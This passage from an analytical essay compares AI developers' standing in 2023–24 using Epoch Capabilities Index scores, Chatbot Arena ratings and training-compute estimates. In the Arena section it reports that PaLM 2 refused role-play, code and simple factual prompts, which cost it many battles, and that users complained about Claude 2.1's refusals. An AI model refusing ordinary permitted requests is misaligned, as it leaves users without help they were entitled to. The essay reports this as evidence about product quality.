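The last step is necessary because the formula uses only the differences between capability and difficulty, so adding ten to every capability and difficulty value would not change its result. A score such as 126 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. Epoch AI estimates that the best available score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024. Claude 2 scores 119.5 and the first GPT-4 scores 126.2, a gap of 6.7 points, or most of a year's progress at that pace.

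The method inherits some problems from its ingredients. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, found that the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond the best models of the time, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also cautions that the fit probably overestimates their difficulty. Few models do well on them, so most of the results lie on the flat bottom of the curve. (GPT-4's 1% on the mock AIME papers is the same sort of result.)

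Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI while being very capable in its own field. DeepSeek's largest coding model of 2023, for example, has an ECI of only 95.6, below LLaMA-13B.

### Counting developers on the ECI scale

Counting the developers that reached ChatGPT's level requires a score for GPT-3.5, which has several. In the September 2026 edition, Epoch AI gives 112.95 for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 118.21 for the November version. The table uses both as thresholds, along with the score for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. It counts only developers that trained their own model, so it excludes Stability AI's Stable Beluga 2, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2.

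| Threshold | 30 June 2023 | 31 July 2023 | 31 Dec 2023 | 31 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June version (112.95) | 2: OpenAI, Google | 4: Anthropic and Meta join | 6: 01.AI and Mistral join | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November version (118.21) | 1: OpenAI | 2: Anthropic joins | 2 | 3: Mistral joins |
| GPT-4, March version (126.19) | 1: OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 2: Anthropic joins |

Anthropic is missing from the June column only because the first Claude has no ECI value. Claude's MMLU score would have put it above GPT-3.5. Claude 2 was released on 11 July and Llama 2 a week later, so a count made in mid-2023 could change within two weeks.

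The choice between the two versions of GPT-3.5 as the threshold matters more than anything else in the table. With the higher threshold, only OpenAI and Anthropic qualify from July to December 2023, which matches the critic's list. The lower threshold adds Google and Meta by July and brings the total to six developers by the end of the year.

Neither threshold is clearly right. Epoch AI relaxed its rules to include older models in an earlier edition, which gives the original GPT-3.5 a score of 118.62. This favours the higher threshold, but the interval around that estimate runs from 104 to 122, which includes both thresholds. Mixtral misses the higher threshold by only 0.17 points, far less than the ten-point width of its own interval.

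Six may be a somewhat generous count. Three of the six, Meta, 01.AI and Mistral, qualify by the end of 2023 through models with open weights. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of such models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than others do, so the index may overstate these models' abilities.

Google's position is especially uncertain. The largest PaLM 2 has an ECI of 114.7, with a 90% interval from 106.0 to 127.1. That range extends from below the score of Meta's LLaMA-65B to above that of GPT-4, so it is consistent with Google being either out of the running or a close rival in June 2023.

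The count of developers at GPT-4 level is much more robust, staying at one throughout 2023 even with a more lenient standard. OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 has an ECI of 121.9, over four points below the March version, and no other developer reached even that before 2024. The nearest was Anthropic, with 121.1 for Claude Instant. That model was supposed to be the lighter of Anthropic's two but scored above Claude 2, which suggests that differences of a point or two don't mean much.

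The index also lacks values for Inflection's models, xAI's first Grok, Baidu's Ernie Bot and any model that Cohere or AI21 had released by March 2024. All the figures in the table are therefore minimums.

Based on these scores, the critic could defend "almost no one" at either level, but the list of developers differs between the two. The ChatGPT-level list includes Anthropic, and whether it also includes Google and Meta depends on a few uncertain points. The GPT-4-level list was shorter than the critic claimed because it did not include Anthropic.

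### How long GPT-4 stayed ahead

On the ECI, GPT-4 was the best released model for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Epoch AI dates Claude 3 Opus to 29 February 2024, although Anthropic announced it four days later. The longest lead since then was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1 from December 2024.

After GPT-4, 17 models took the lead between March 2024 and June 2026, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The figures start with GPT-4, so an earlier model could have led for longer than GPT-4 did, but Epoch AI considers this unlikely.

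The date on which GPT-4 lost the lead is much less secure than "352 days" suggests. In the September 2026 edition, Epoch AI gives these values:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.19 | 120.78 to 130.06 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 126.51 | 122.14 to 128.87 |

Claude 3 Opus scores a third of a point higher than GPT-4, and its whole interval lies inside GPT-4's, so it is fairest to say that Anthropic had matched GPT-4. If overtaking means that the intervals no longer overlap, the first model to overtake GPT-4 was OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, a year and a half after GPT-4's release. That standard is very strict, whereas Epoch AI notes that it counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader.

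The intervals are wide because few benchmarks have results for models of that age. Epoch AI says the index at one stage used 1,123 results for 147 models on 39 benchmarks, an average of fewer than eight results per model. In an earlier edition, GPT-4's interval was 18 points wide, from 114.6 to 132.7. In the September 2026 edition it is half as wide, but the interval for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, is barely two points wide.

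Google released Gemini Ultra three weeks before Epoch's date for Claude 3 Opus, but Gemini Ultra has no ECI value. If its value were slightly above GPT-4's, which is plausible given the MMLU results, Google would have ended GPT-4's lead after 331 days.

None of these corrections would make the lead short. It lasted a year partly because OpenAI did not release anything clearly better either. GPT-4 Turbo, which it announced in November 2023, has an ECI of 125.98, slightly lower than that of the original GPT-4.

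The later median of seven weeks is for individual models rather than developers, and OpenAI often replaced its own leading model. Its o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, and together the two kept OpenAI in the lead for 194 days. From o3 in April 2025 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro that November, OpenAI held the lead for 216 days with four successive models. In the September 2026 edition, the lead passed from one developer to another only nine times between GPT-4's release and June 2026. Of the 17 models that took the lead, OpenAI had trained twelve, Anthropic three and Google two.

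## How users rated the systems in blind comparisons

Test scores are a poor guide to whether people like a chatbot's answers. LMSYS, the research group behind MT-bench, tried to measure users' preferences directly with Chatbot Arena, a free website it opened in spring 2023. A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can keep chatting or vote for one model, a tie, or "both are bad". The website reveals the models' names only after the vote.

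Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that about 240,000 votes had come in from 90,000 users by January 2024. They filtered out conversations that named a model or its developer, because those votes might not have been blind. Users write their own prompts, so a developer cannot collect the questions in advance the way it could with MMLU.

### How votes become ratings

A model's share of wins depends on which opponents it happened to meet. LMSYS dealt with this by borrowing the Elo system from chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains. On the usual chess scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

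P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. Models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A lead of 100 points gives an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%.

The system adjusts both ratings after every vote:

new R_A = old R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. E_A is the result the ratings predicted, and K controls the size of the adjustment. If K is 4, a model with an expected win rate of 74% gains about one point when it wins and drops about three when it loses.

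As on the Epoch Capabilities Index, only the differences between ratings are meaningful. A rating can also change a lot without any change in the model. LMSYS's own Vicuna-13B topped the first leaderboard with 1169 points. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude joined the following week, and Vicuna-13B dropped to 1083 (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)*, 2023).

### The leaderboard of May 2023

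The leaderboard of 25 May is the best record of what users thought shortly before the critic wrote. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) ranked 17 models using 27,000 votes. These were the top eight, with GPT-4's expected win rate against each of the others:

| Place | Model | Developer | Rating | GPT-4 should win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 1225 | |
| 2 | Claude-v1 | Anthropic | 1195 | 54% |
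| 3 | Claude-instant-v1 | Anthropic | 1153 | 60% |
| 4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | 1143 | 62% |
| 5 | Vicuna-13B | Meta's LLaMA, tuned by LMSYS | 1054 | 73% |
| 6 | PaLM 2 | Google | 1042 | 74% |
| 7 | Vicuna-7B | Meta's LLaMA, tuned by LMSYS | 1007 | 78% |
| 8 | Koala-13B | Meta's LLaMA, tuned at Berkeley | 980 | 80% |

OpenAI and Anthropic had the top four models. GPT-3.5, in fourth place, was 89 points ahead of Vicuna-13B in fifth, a larger gap than the 82 points between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. This supports the critic's "almost no one" more strongly than any of the test scores do, and it doesn't depend on choosing between two versions of GPT-3.5.

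The Arena ratings also favour Anthropic more than the tests do. Claude-v1's MMLU score was about a third of the way from GPT-3.5's to GPT-4's, but its Arena rating was nearly two thirds of the way. In LMSYS's June update, the rating was halfway. Users evidently saw Claude as a near rival to GPT-4, which exam scores would not have suggested.

LMSYS reported that in the first two weeks, Claude won 32 of the 66 battles with GPT-4 that did not end in a tie. With so few battles, Claude's true win rate could have been anywhere from about 37% to 60%.

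The ratings do not match the results of every pairing either. GPT-4 won 79% of its non-tied battles with GPT-3.5 in the same two weeks, while their ratings implied 66%. Some of that difference comes from ties, which Elo counts as half a win for each side. A single rating per model also cannot reflect unusually good results against one opponent and bad results against another.

### Why PaLM 2 came sixth

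Google's PaLM 2 had been in about 1,800 battles by then. It won 53% of those against Vicuna-13B, despite its lower rating, and LMSYS considered the two practically equal. It struggled against weaker opponents, losing 21.6% of all its battles to chatbots outside the top four, compared with 12.8% for GPT-3.5.

LMSYS roughly estimated that PaLM 2 lost 20.9% of its battles because it declined to answer. It refused many role-play requests, including ones to imitate a computer terminal, and often refused prompts containing code. It sometimes refused easy, uncontroversial factual questions too.

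PaLM 2 did even worse when LMSYS used only non-English conversations, coming 16th of 17 models. It tended not to answer questions in Chinese, Spanish or Hebrew, and LMSYS could not reproduce several of the multilingual examples in Google's technical report.

LMSYS recalculated the ratings after excluding non-English conversations and those in which PaLM 2 gave no answer. It described the result as a hypothetical upper bound on PaLM 2's rating, since the recalculation does not penalize the model for either weakness.

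By a rough calculation, refusals alone could account for much of PaLM 2's 101-point deficit to GPT-3.5. The May ratings imply that PaLM 2 should score 36% against GPT-3.5. If it lost about 21% of battles by refusing, it earned that 36% from the remaining 79%, so it scored about 45% when it answered, which corresponds to a deficit of about 30 points. LMSYS's wording could also mean that refusals caused a fifth of PaLM 2's *losses*, in which case the deficit would be about 60. On either reading, PaLM 2 would have moved above Vicuna-13B but stayed below GPT-3.5. Leaving out other languages would have raised its rating somewhat further.

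Whether to make this correction depends on the question. The uncorrected sixth place is fair evidence of what Google was offering, since a product is worse for users when it refuses their requests for help, but it is weaker evidence of what Google could build. LMSYS considered the penalty for refusals a flaw in the Arena, because casual users are more likely to mark down a refusal than a subtly wrong answer.

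LMSYS tested a chat version of PaLM 2 that Google sold through its cloud service, not Bard itself. Bard ran on a model from the same family, but Google could have tuned that model differently, and the Arena had no separate rating for Bard at the time.

PaLM 2 fell in the rankings over the year. It was eighth among the rated models in June, behind three tuned versions of LLaMA. By 8 November it was 23rd with 996 points, in a copy of the leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (2023). Most of the models that had passed it were open-weight and did not exist in May.

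### Who was missing and who voted

Cohere, AI21, Inflection, Baidu and Alibaba were missing from this leaderboard too, and Zhipu's only entry, the small ChatGLM-6B, came 14th. LMSYS needed open weights or API access to include a model, and it had too little computing power to add every model people requested. The top four were therefore only the highest rated of the models it included. Inflection's Pi, for example, might have done well with people who wanted a friendly conversation.

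LMSYS also had a stake in the result because it made Vicuna, which finished just above Google's model. Blind voting makes favouritism difficult, but Vicuna may have had an advantage because LMSYS tuned it on shared ChatGPT conversations. It could have picked up ChatGPT's manner without much of its knowledge. Vicuna's MMLU score was far below GPT-3.5's.

Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. About 77% of the conversations were in English. The average conversation had 1.3 turns, so most votes came after a single question and are weak evidence of how a chatbot performs over an hour's work.

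To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge samples of the same battles. The students did not know which model had written which answer. They looked up the facts and spent three to five minutes on each battle. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time. Two students agreed with each other 79% of the time on one sample and 90% on the other.

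Arena users preferred GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-3.5 in 76.3% of the sampled battles, while the two students preferred it in 82.5% and 89.4%. Chiang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to ordinary users missing factual errors. The Arena therefore probably made weaker models, perhaps including Claude-v1, look closer to GPT-4 than they were.

Easy prompts have a similar effect. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Meta's Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% of those on film recommendations. If most visitors had asked about films, the two models would have had almost the same rating.

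### Open-weight models reach ChatGPT level

LMSYS's December 2023 *Chatbot Arena* update replaced Elo with the Bradley-Terry model. Elo gives more weight to recent games, which suits chess players because their skill changes, but a language model with fixed parameters doesn't improve or decline. Bradley-Terry uses the same S-shaped curve as Elo but fits all the ratings at once, choosing the set that makes the whole record of votes most probable, so the order of the votes no longer matters.

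LMSYS found that the two methods gave very similar average ratings. Even so, it would be a mistake to compare May's numbers directly with December's, because the method, the opponents and the voters had all changed. GPT-3.5's fall from 1143 to 1112 does not mean that it got worse. The gaps within each table are safer to compare, and these are some of December's ratings:

| Model | Developer | Rating |
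|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 1217 |
| GPT-4, June version | OpenAI | 1153 |
| Claude 2.1 | Anthropic | 1118 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June version | OpenAI | 1112 |
| Claude Instant | Anthropic | 1108 |
| Tulu 2 70B | Meta's Llama 2, tuned by others | 1105 |
| Yi-34B | 01.AI | 1102 |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | 1069 |

The 89-point drop below GPT-3.5 had disappeared. Tulu 2 and Yi-34B were within ten points of GPT-3.5, so users would be expected to prefer GPT-3.5 to either model only about 51% of the time. Each had around 3,000 votes, too few to be confident of a gap that small. By this measure, 01.AI had roughly reached ChatGPT's level a year after ChatGPT's launch, and so had Meta if versions of Llama 2 tuned by others count. Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 was 43 points behind GPT-3.5.

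Anthropic's models had meanwhile become less popular with voters. In the November table Claude 2 was 25 points below the first Claude, although it had higher scores on both MMLU and MT-bench, and in December Claude 2.1 was only six points above GPT-3.5. Voters may again have been rating models lower for refusing requests, which users often complained about in Claude 2.1.

The November table put the first Claude only 16 points behind GPT-4, but GPT-4's rating combined votes for the March version and the lower-rated June update. When LMSYS separated them in December, the March version had 1201 points and the June version 1152. LMSYS wasn't sure why. It suggested that the mix of users might have changed, that the March version had not faced the newer models, or that people really did prefer the March version.

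### Google and Anthropic catch up with GPT-4

On 26 January 2024, Bard entered the leaderboard in second place, behind GPT-4 Turbo and ahead of both older versions of GPT-4. It ran on a new version of Gemini Pro, Google's mid-tier model. The Decoder's *Google releases new Bard Gemini model that is on par with GPT-4* (2024) pointed out that Bard had only about 3,000 votes at that point, compared with up to 30,000 for the GPT-4 models.

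Bard could also search the web, which the GPT-4 models in the Arena could not. In the same table, reproduced in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT finally has competition* (2024), Gemini Pro ranked ninth when used through Google's API without web access. Bard's second place is therefore weak evidence that Google had trained a better model than GPT-4, though web search is a legitimate part of a product. The gap between the two rankings is also a reason to doubt that the cloud version of PaLM 2 was a good stand-in for Bard in May 2023.

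Two months later, Anthropic had the highest-rated model. Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* reported ratings of 1253 for Claude 3 Opus, 1251 for GPT-4 Turbo's November version and 1248 for its January version. All three shared rank 1, because LMSYS ranks one model below another only when their margins of error don't overlap. The original GPT-4 had a rating of 1185, so users should have preferred Opus to it about 60% of the time.

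These votes change the account of GPT-4's long lead. The Epoch Capabilities Index put GPT-4 Turbo slightly below the original GPT-4, but Arena users rated it 66 points higher. If the users were right, OpenAI improved on the original GPT-4 in November 2023, and Anthropic did not match the newer model until Opus.

Gemini Pro had 1203 points in the March table, with more than 12,000 votes, so Google was still ahead of the original GPT-4 after the extra voting. Three developers were therefore above the original GPT-4 by the end of March 2024, though the caveat about web access still applies. Mistral Large was 28 points below the original GPT-4, and the table did not include Gemini Ultra or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

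In *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) counted 18 organisations with a model rated above the original GPT-4 at the end of 2024. He recalled writing a year earlier that nobody outside OpenAI knew how to build such a model. The 18 include OpenAI and at least two organisations, Princeton and NexusFlow, that qualified by tuning models others had trained. Excluding these three, about 15 developers had a model rated above the original GPT-4 21 months after its release.

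### Selective testing and the effect of style

As the Arena became influential, developers had more reason to aim for a high rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) warned in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that benchmarks become easier to distort as they grow in importance. Much of the criticism in spring 2025 concerned selective testing, in which a developer tries several unreleased versions of a model in the Arena and publishes only the best result.

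Picking the highest-rated of several versions can raise a rating even if the versions are equally good. If chance typically moves each measured rating about 10 points from its true value, the best of ten identical versions will come out about 15 points too high on average. If the versions differ, the developer can also pick the one that best suits Arena voters and release a different one. Willison (2025) quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that the model Meta released was not tuned for the Arena and so ranked lower.

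None of this can explain the top of the May 2023 leaderboard. OpenAI and Anthropic had released GPT-4 and Claude in March, before the Arena opened, and LMSYS added PaLM 2 through Google's public cloud service. The early 2024 ratings are more open to doubt, because by then LMSYS was working with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral to include their latest models.

Voters may also reward long or neatly formatted answers regardless of their content. The Arena later added a second ranking that adjusts for style. In a March 2025 copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, this adjustment moved the original GPT-4 from 84th to 64th. Some of the newer models had overtaken it partly because of how their answers were presented.

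However, adjusting for style hardly changes the number of organisations with a model above GPT-4. In that table, 21 organisations had one in the ordinary ranking, and all except Microsoft still did after the adjustment. No comparable adjustment exists for May 2023, and style could well have decided the order of Vicuna-13B and PaLM 2, which were only 12 points apart. Style is much less likely to explain the 101-point gap between PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, because many of PaLM 2's losses came from not answering at all.

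## Who had the computing power to train at this level

Test scores and user votes only cover released models. Training compute helps show which other developers could have built a frontier model. Few companies published this figure in 2023, so outsiders usually have to estimate it.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. One needs only the size of the model and the amount of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

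To process a token, a model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 2 is a convenient example, because Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, gave both numbers. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens:

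6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice, usually 30% to 50%. Touvron and colleagues reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, which can do at most 312 trillion operations a second. The two methods give the same estimate if the chips ran at about 43% of top speed, well inside the usual range.

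Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 25 times as much as Llama 2 70B. That would have taken two to three and a half months on the 25,000 A100s that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used. Llama 2 70B would have taken under three days on the same chips, or five weeks on 2,000 of them. Many more organisations could therefore train a model like Llama 2 than one like GPT-4.

### The largest models of 2022 to early 2024

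These estimates come from *Compute-intensive models*, a table in Epoch AI's database. The TPU is Google's own AI chip, and the H100 is Nvidia's successor to the A100.

| Date | Model | Developer | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Confidence | Chips, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2022 | PaLM | Google | 2.5 | Confident | 6,144 TPU v4 |
| Nov 2022 | GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 2.6 | Speculative | |
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 21 | Speculative | 25,000 A100 |
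| May 2023 | PaLM 2 | Google | 7.3 | Likely | |
| Jul 2023 | Claude 2 | Anthropic | 3.9 | Speculative | |
| Sep 2023 | Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | 3.8 | Confident | 4,096 A100 |
| Sep 2023 | Titan | Amazon | 4.8 | Likely | 13,760 A100 |
| Nov 2023 | Grok-1 | xAI | 2.9 | Likely | |
| Nov 2023 | Inflection-2 | Inflection | 10 | Confident | 5,000 H100 |
| Dec 2023 | Gemini Ultra | Google | 50 | Speculative | 57,000 TPU v4 |
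| Jan 2024 | GLM-4 | Zhipu | 12 | Likely | |
| Feb 2024 | Mistral Large | Mistral | 11 | Likely | |
| Mar 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 16 | Speculative | |

"Confident" means that Epoch AI is 90% sure the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate. The factor is 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". The estimate for Claude 2 is Speculative, and its range of 0.12 to 120 on the table's scale is too wide to show whether Anthropic had trained at GPT-4's scale by July 2023. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 its own, narrower range of 8.2 to 44, although that range is based on second-hand reports of OpenAI's hardware and training time. The PaLM 2 estimate relies on a leak to CNBC.

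Some of the compute estimates also depend on test scores. Epoch AI had no training details for Claude 3 Opus, so it estimated how much compute would normally produce the model's benchmark results. That estimate therefore adds little to what the results already showed. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the answers were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

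### How many developers had trained at GPT-4's scale

Epoch AI uses 10^25 FLOP of training compute as the threshold for GPT-4's scale, and its *Data on AI Models* lists GPT-4 as the first model to reach it. In June 2023, OpenAI was the only developer that had announced a model of that scale. Inflection and Google had also done so by the end of the year. By Epoch's estimates, Anthropic announced its first in March 2024, after Zhipu and Mistral.

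The number of developers at the frontier depends on the compute threshold. Inflection-2 used about half of GPT-4's estimated compute, and a threshold of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would leave only OpenAI and Google at the end of 2023. But if GPT-4's true compute was at the bottom of its estimated range, Google had nearly matched OpenAI by May 2023 with PaLM 2.

Three is also a minimum, because *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) could not count models that developers kept secret. It also did not try to count the organisations able to train a model at this level.

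By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and could not rule out 22 more. The 33 came from 12 developers, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounting for 19 of them. Another of the 12 was the oil company Saudi Aramco, which trained a 250-billion-parameter model on data that included 90 years of company records. Hardly anyone would call that model a competitor to ChatGPT, even though Aramco had enough compute to train at this level.

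The frontier had moved to larger training runs by 2025, so the spread of GPT-4-scale training to 12 developers that year doesn't mean that all 12 were at the frontier. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. It estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 24 times GPT-4's compute.

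### Chips, money and people

Nvidia could not make H100s fast enough to meet demand in 2023. The research firm Omdia estimated, according to press reports, that Microsoft and Meta each received about 150,000 that year, and Google, Amazon and Oracle about 50,000 each. These rough figures cover deliveries rather than total holdings, and they understate Google's position because Google also had its TPUs. The H100's top speed is about three times the A100's, so any of the five could in principle have built a cluster as fast as GPT-4's from one year's deliveries, though all five also needed chips for cloud customers or other products.

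The cost of training a model at this scale depended on whether the developer had to buy the chips. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimates that the final training run cost $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra, including electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. Buying GPT-4's hardware outright would have cost about $800 million. The difference is large because a training run takes only a few months, and the owner can use the chips for something else afterwards.

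Renting the chips would have cost a developer more than $40 million but far less than $800 million. When Cottier and colleagues used public rental prices instead, their cost estimates were about twice as high on average, which suggests roughly $80 million for GPT-4. A well-funded start-up could have afforded that if a cloud company had enough chips to rent out.

Developers need compute for experiments, failed attempts and tuning as well as for the final training run. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the total is between 1.2 and 4 times the compute used in the final run. On that assumption, the hardware cost of developing GPT-4 was about $90 million. Staff pay, including shares, made up between 29% and 49% of the total cost of the four models they studied.

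It is harder to measure how scarce the people were, because staffing figures don't show how many people elsewhere could have done the same work. OpenAI credited 25 contributors on GPT-3 and 284 on GPT-4, while Google credited 941 on Gemini. Most did not work on the model full-time. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues' middle assumption was that each contributor spent 20% of a full-time job on it, or about 57 full-time staff in total.

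Mistral's history suggests that a small team with the right experience could catch up quickly. Two of its three founders had worked on LLaMA at Meta, and the third came from Google's DeepMind. They started the company in April 2023 and released Mistral Large in February 2024, after a training run that reportedly cost less than €20 million. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about half as much compute as GPT-4's. Mistral trained after H100s became available and started when everyone knew that a model like GPT-4 was possible, so a team that tried the same thing in 2022 would have found it harder.

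### What the cloud partnerships mean for the count

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic owned enough chips to train its largest models, and both used chips from companies that also invested in them. The sums below are those the companies announced or the press commonly reported.

| Investor | Developer | Investment | Computing arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $1 billion in 2019; reportedly $10 billion more from January 2023 | Azure as exclusive cloud provider |
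| Google | Anthropic | $300 million in early 2023; up to $2 billion more from October | Access to Google's cloud, including TPUs |
| Amazon | Anthropic | Up to $4 billion from September 2023 | Amazon as main cloud provider; use of Amazon's own AI chips |

These deals don't change the critic's count, because OpenAI and Anthropic trained their own models. But both companies depended on their investors for compute. If Google had refused to rent chips to Anthropic in early 2023, Anthropic would have had to turn to one of the few other large suppliers during a shortage.

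Anthropic rented its chips from partners, so if it had never existed, those chips and most of the money it raised would still have been available to other developers. Google could have used its TPUs itself or rented them to another start-up. Other developers would probably have replaced some of the lost competition, although nobody can say how much or how soon.

Amazon's experience is a reason to doubt that the replacement would have been quick. It trained Titan on 13,760 A100s for 48 days, using somewhat more compute than Epoch AI's central estimate for Claude 2, but Titan attracted little attention as a rival to ChatGPT. Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic in September 2023, the same week Epoch AI lists for Titan's release. That investment is hard to explain if Amazon, which had plenty of chips and money, expected to match Claude easily on its own.

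### Meta and Google had the chips

Meta could probably have trained a model at GPT-4's scale in mid-2023. According to Meta, one of the two clusters it used for Llama 2, the Research SuperCluster, had about 16,000 A100s by May 2023. Running at 40% of top speed, they would have needed about four months to reach that scale, 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Meta used a twenty-fifth as much compute to train the largest Llama 2 model. Touvron and colleagues saw no sign that the models had stopped improving when training ended, so more compute would very likely have produced a better model.

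Meta first passed 10^25 FLOP with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4's release. It trained that model on 16,384 H100s and used about 45 times as much compute as it had for Llama 2 70B. A lack of chips doesn't seem to explain the whole delay. Meta may have had other uses for its chips, or may not have been confident that it knew how to run a training job of that size. The compute estimates are consistent with both explanations.

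Llama 2 70B also shows that compute and capability are only loosely connected. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3.5 used about three times as much compute, yet Llama 2 scored almost as well on MMLU (68.9% against 70.0%) and on the GSM8K math problems (56.8% against 57.1%). It did much worse on the HumanEval coding tasks (29.9% against 48.1%). Touvron and colleagues thought that earlier open models could not replace ChatGPT, Bard or Claude because those products had been heavily tuned. This tuning was expensive, and the companies rarely explained it in enough detail for others to copy.

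Google is the clearer case, because it had already trained models at this level. PaLM used about as much compute as GPT-3.5, and Google announced it nearly eight months before ChatGPT came out. PaLM 2 used nearly three times as much. In scores collected by Touvron and colleagues, the largest version of PaLM 2 got 78.3% on MMLU and 80.7% on GSM8K, far above GPT-3.5 on both. But in May 2023, Arena users clearly preferred GPT-3.5 to the chat version of PaLM 2, which was not the largest version.

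Training at GPT-4's scale was a bigger step for Google. PaLM's training took the equivalent of 6,144 TPUs running for 57 days. At the same efficiency, a training run of GPT-4's size would have needed about 51,000 TPUs for that long. It is unclear whether Google could have set aside that many in 2022, when OpenAI was training GPT-4. It evidently could in 2023, if Epoch AI is right that Gemini Ultra was trained on 57,000 TPUs and used more than twice GPT-4's compute. A shortage of computing power might explain why Google had no model at GPT-4's level in June 2023, but not why its chatbot was less popular than GPT-3.5.

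## Whether Google was a serious competitor

Google had enough computing power to match GPT-3.5, but its chatbot was less popular. Whether Google was a serious competitor depends on what "serious competitor" means. It could mean a company that had models as good as anyone's in the laboratory, one that offered products people might choose over ChatGPT, or one that could catch up soon enough to worry OpenAI.

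The critic seems to have meant products, but the conclusion about OpenAI's pace depends at least as much on Google's ability to catch up.

### What Google had in its laboratories

The transformer is weak evidence of Google's position in 2023, though people who call Google strong in research usually point to it. Google had published the design in 2017, and by 2023 its rivals had been building on it for years. *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, tested it on machine translation. The larger version scored 28.4 for English to German on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, and beat the best earlier systems by more than 2 points. Training took three and a half days on eight chips.

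Google's language models of 2022 are better evidence. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, trained more than 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) concluded that developers who double the number of parameters should also double the number of training tokens, and that existing models had been trained on far too little text. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as its older model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla scored over 7 percentage points higher on MMLU.

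Google's other laboratories were working on versions of PaLM. In October 2022 they described Flan-PaLM, which they had made by tuning PaLM on a large collection of tasks written as instructions. OpenAI listed its MMLU score in the GPT-4 report, along with that of U-PaLM, and both were higher than GPT-3.5's:

| Model | Developer | First public | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022, paper only | 67.5 |
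| U-PaLM | Google | October 2022, paper only | 70.7 |
| Flan-PaLM | Google | October 2022, paper only | 75.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | November 2022, in ChatGPT | 70.0 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023, in ChatGPT Plus | 86.4 |

A month before ChatGPT came out, Google had published a higher MMLU score for Flan-PaLM than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, would get. The two scores are not quite comparable. OpenAI listed Flan-PaLM in a column that allowed tuning for a particular benchmark, and compared its own models more directly with Google's U-PaLM, which led GPT-3.5 by only 0.7 points.

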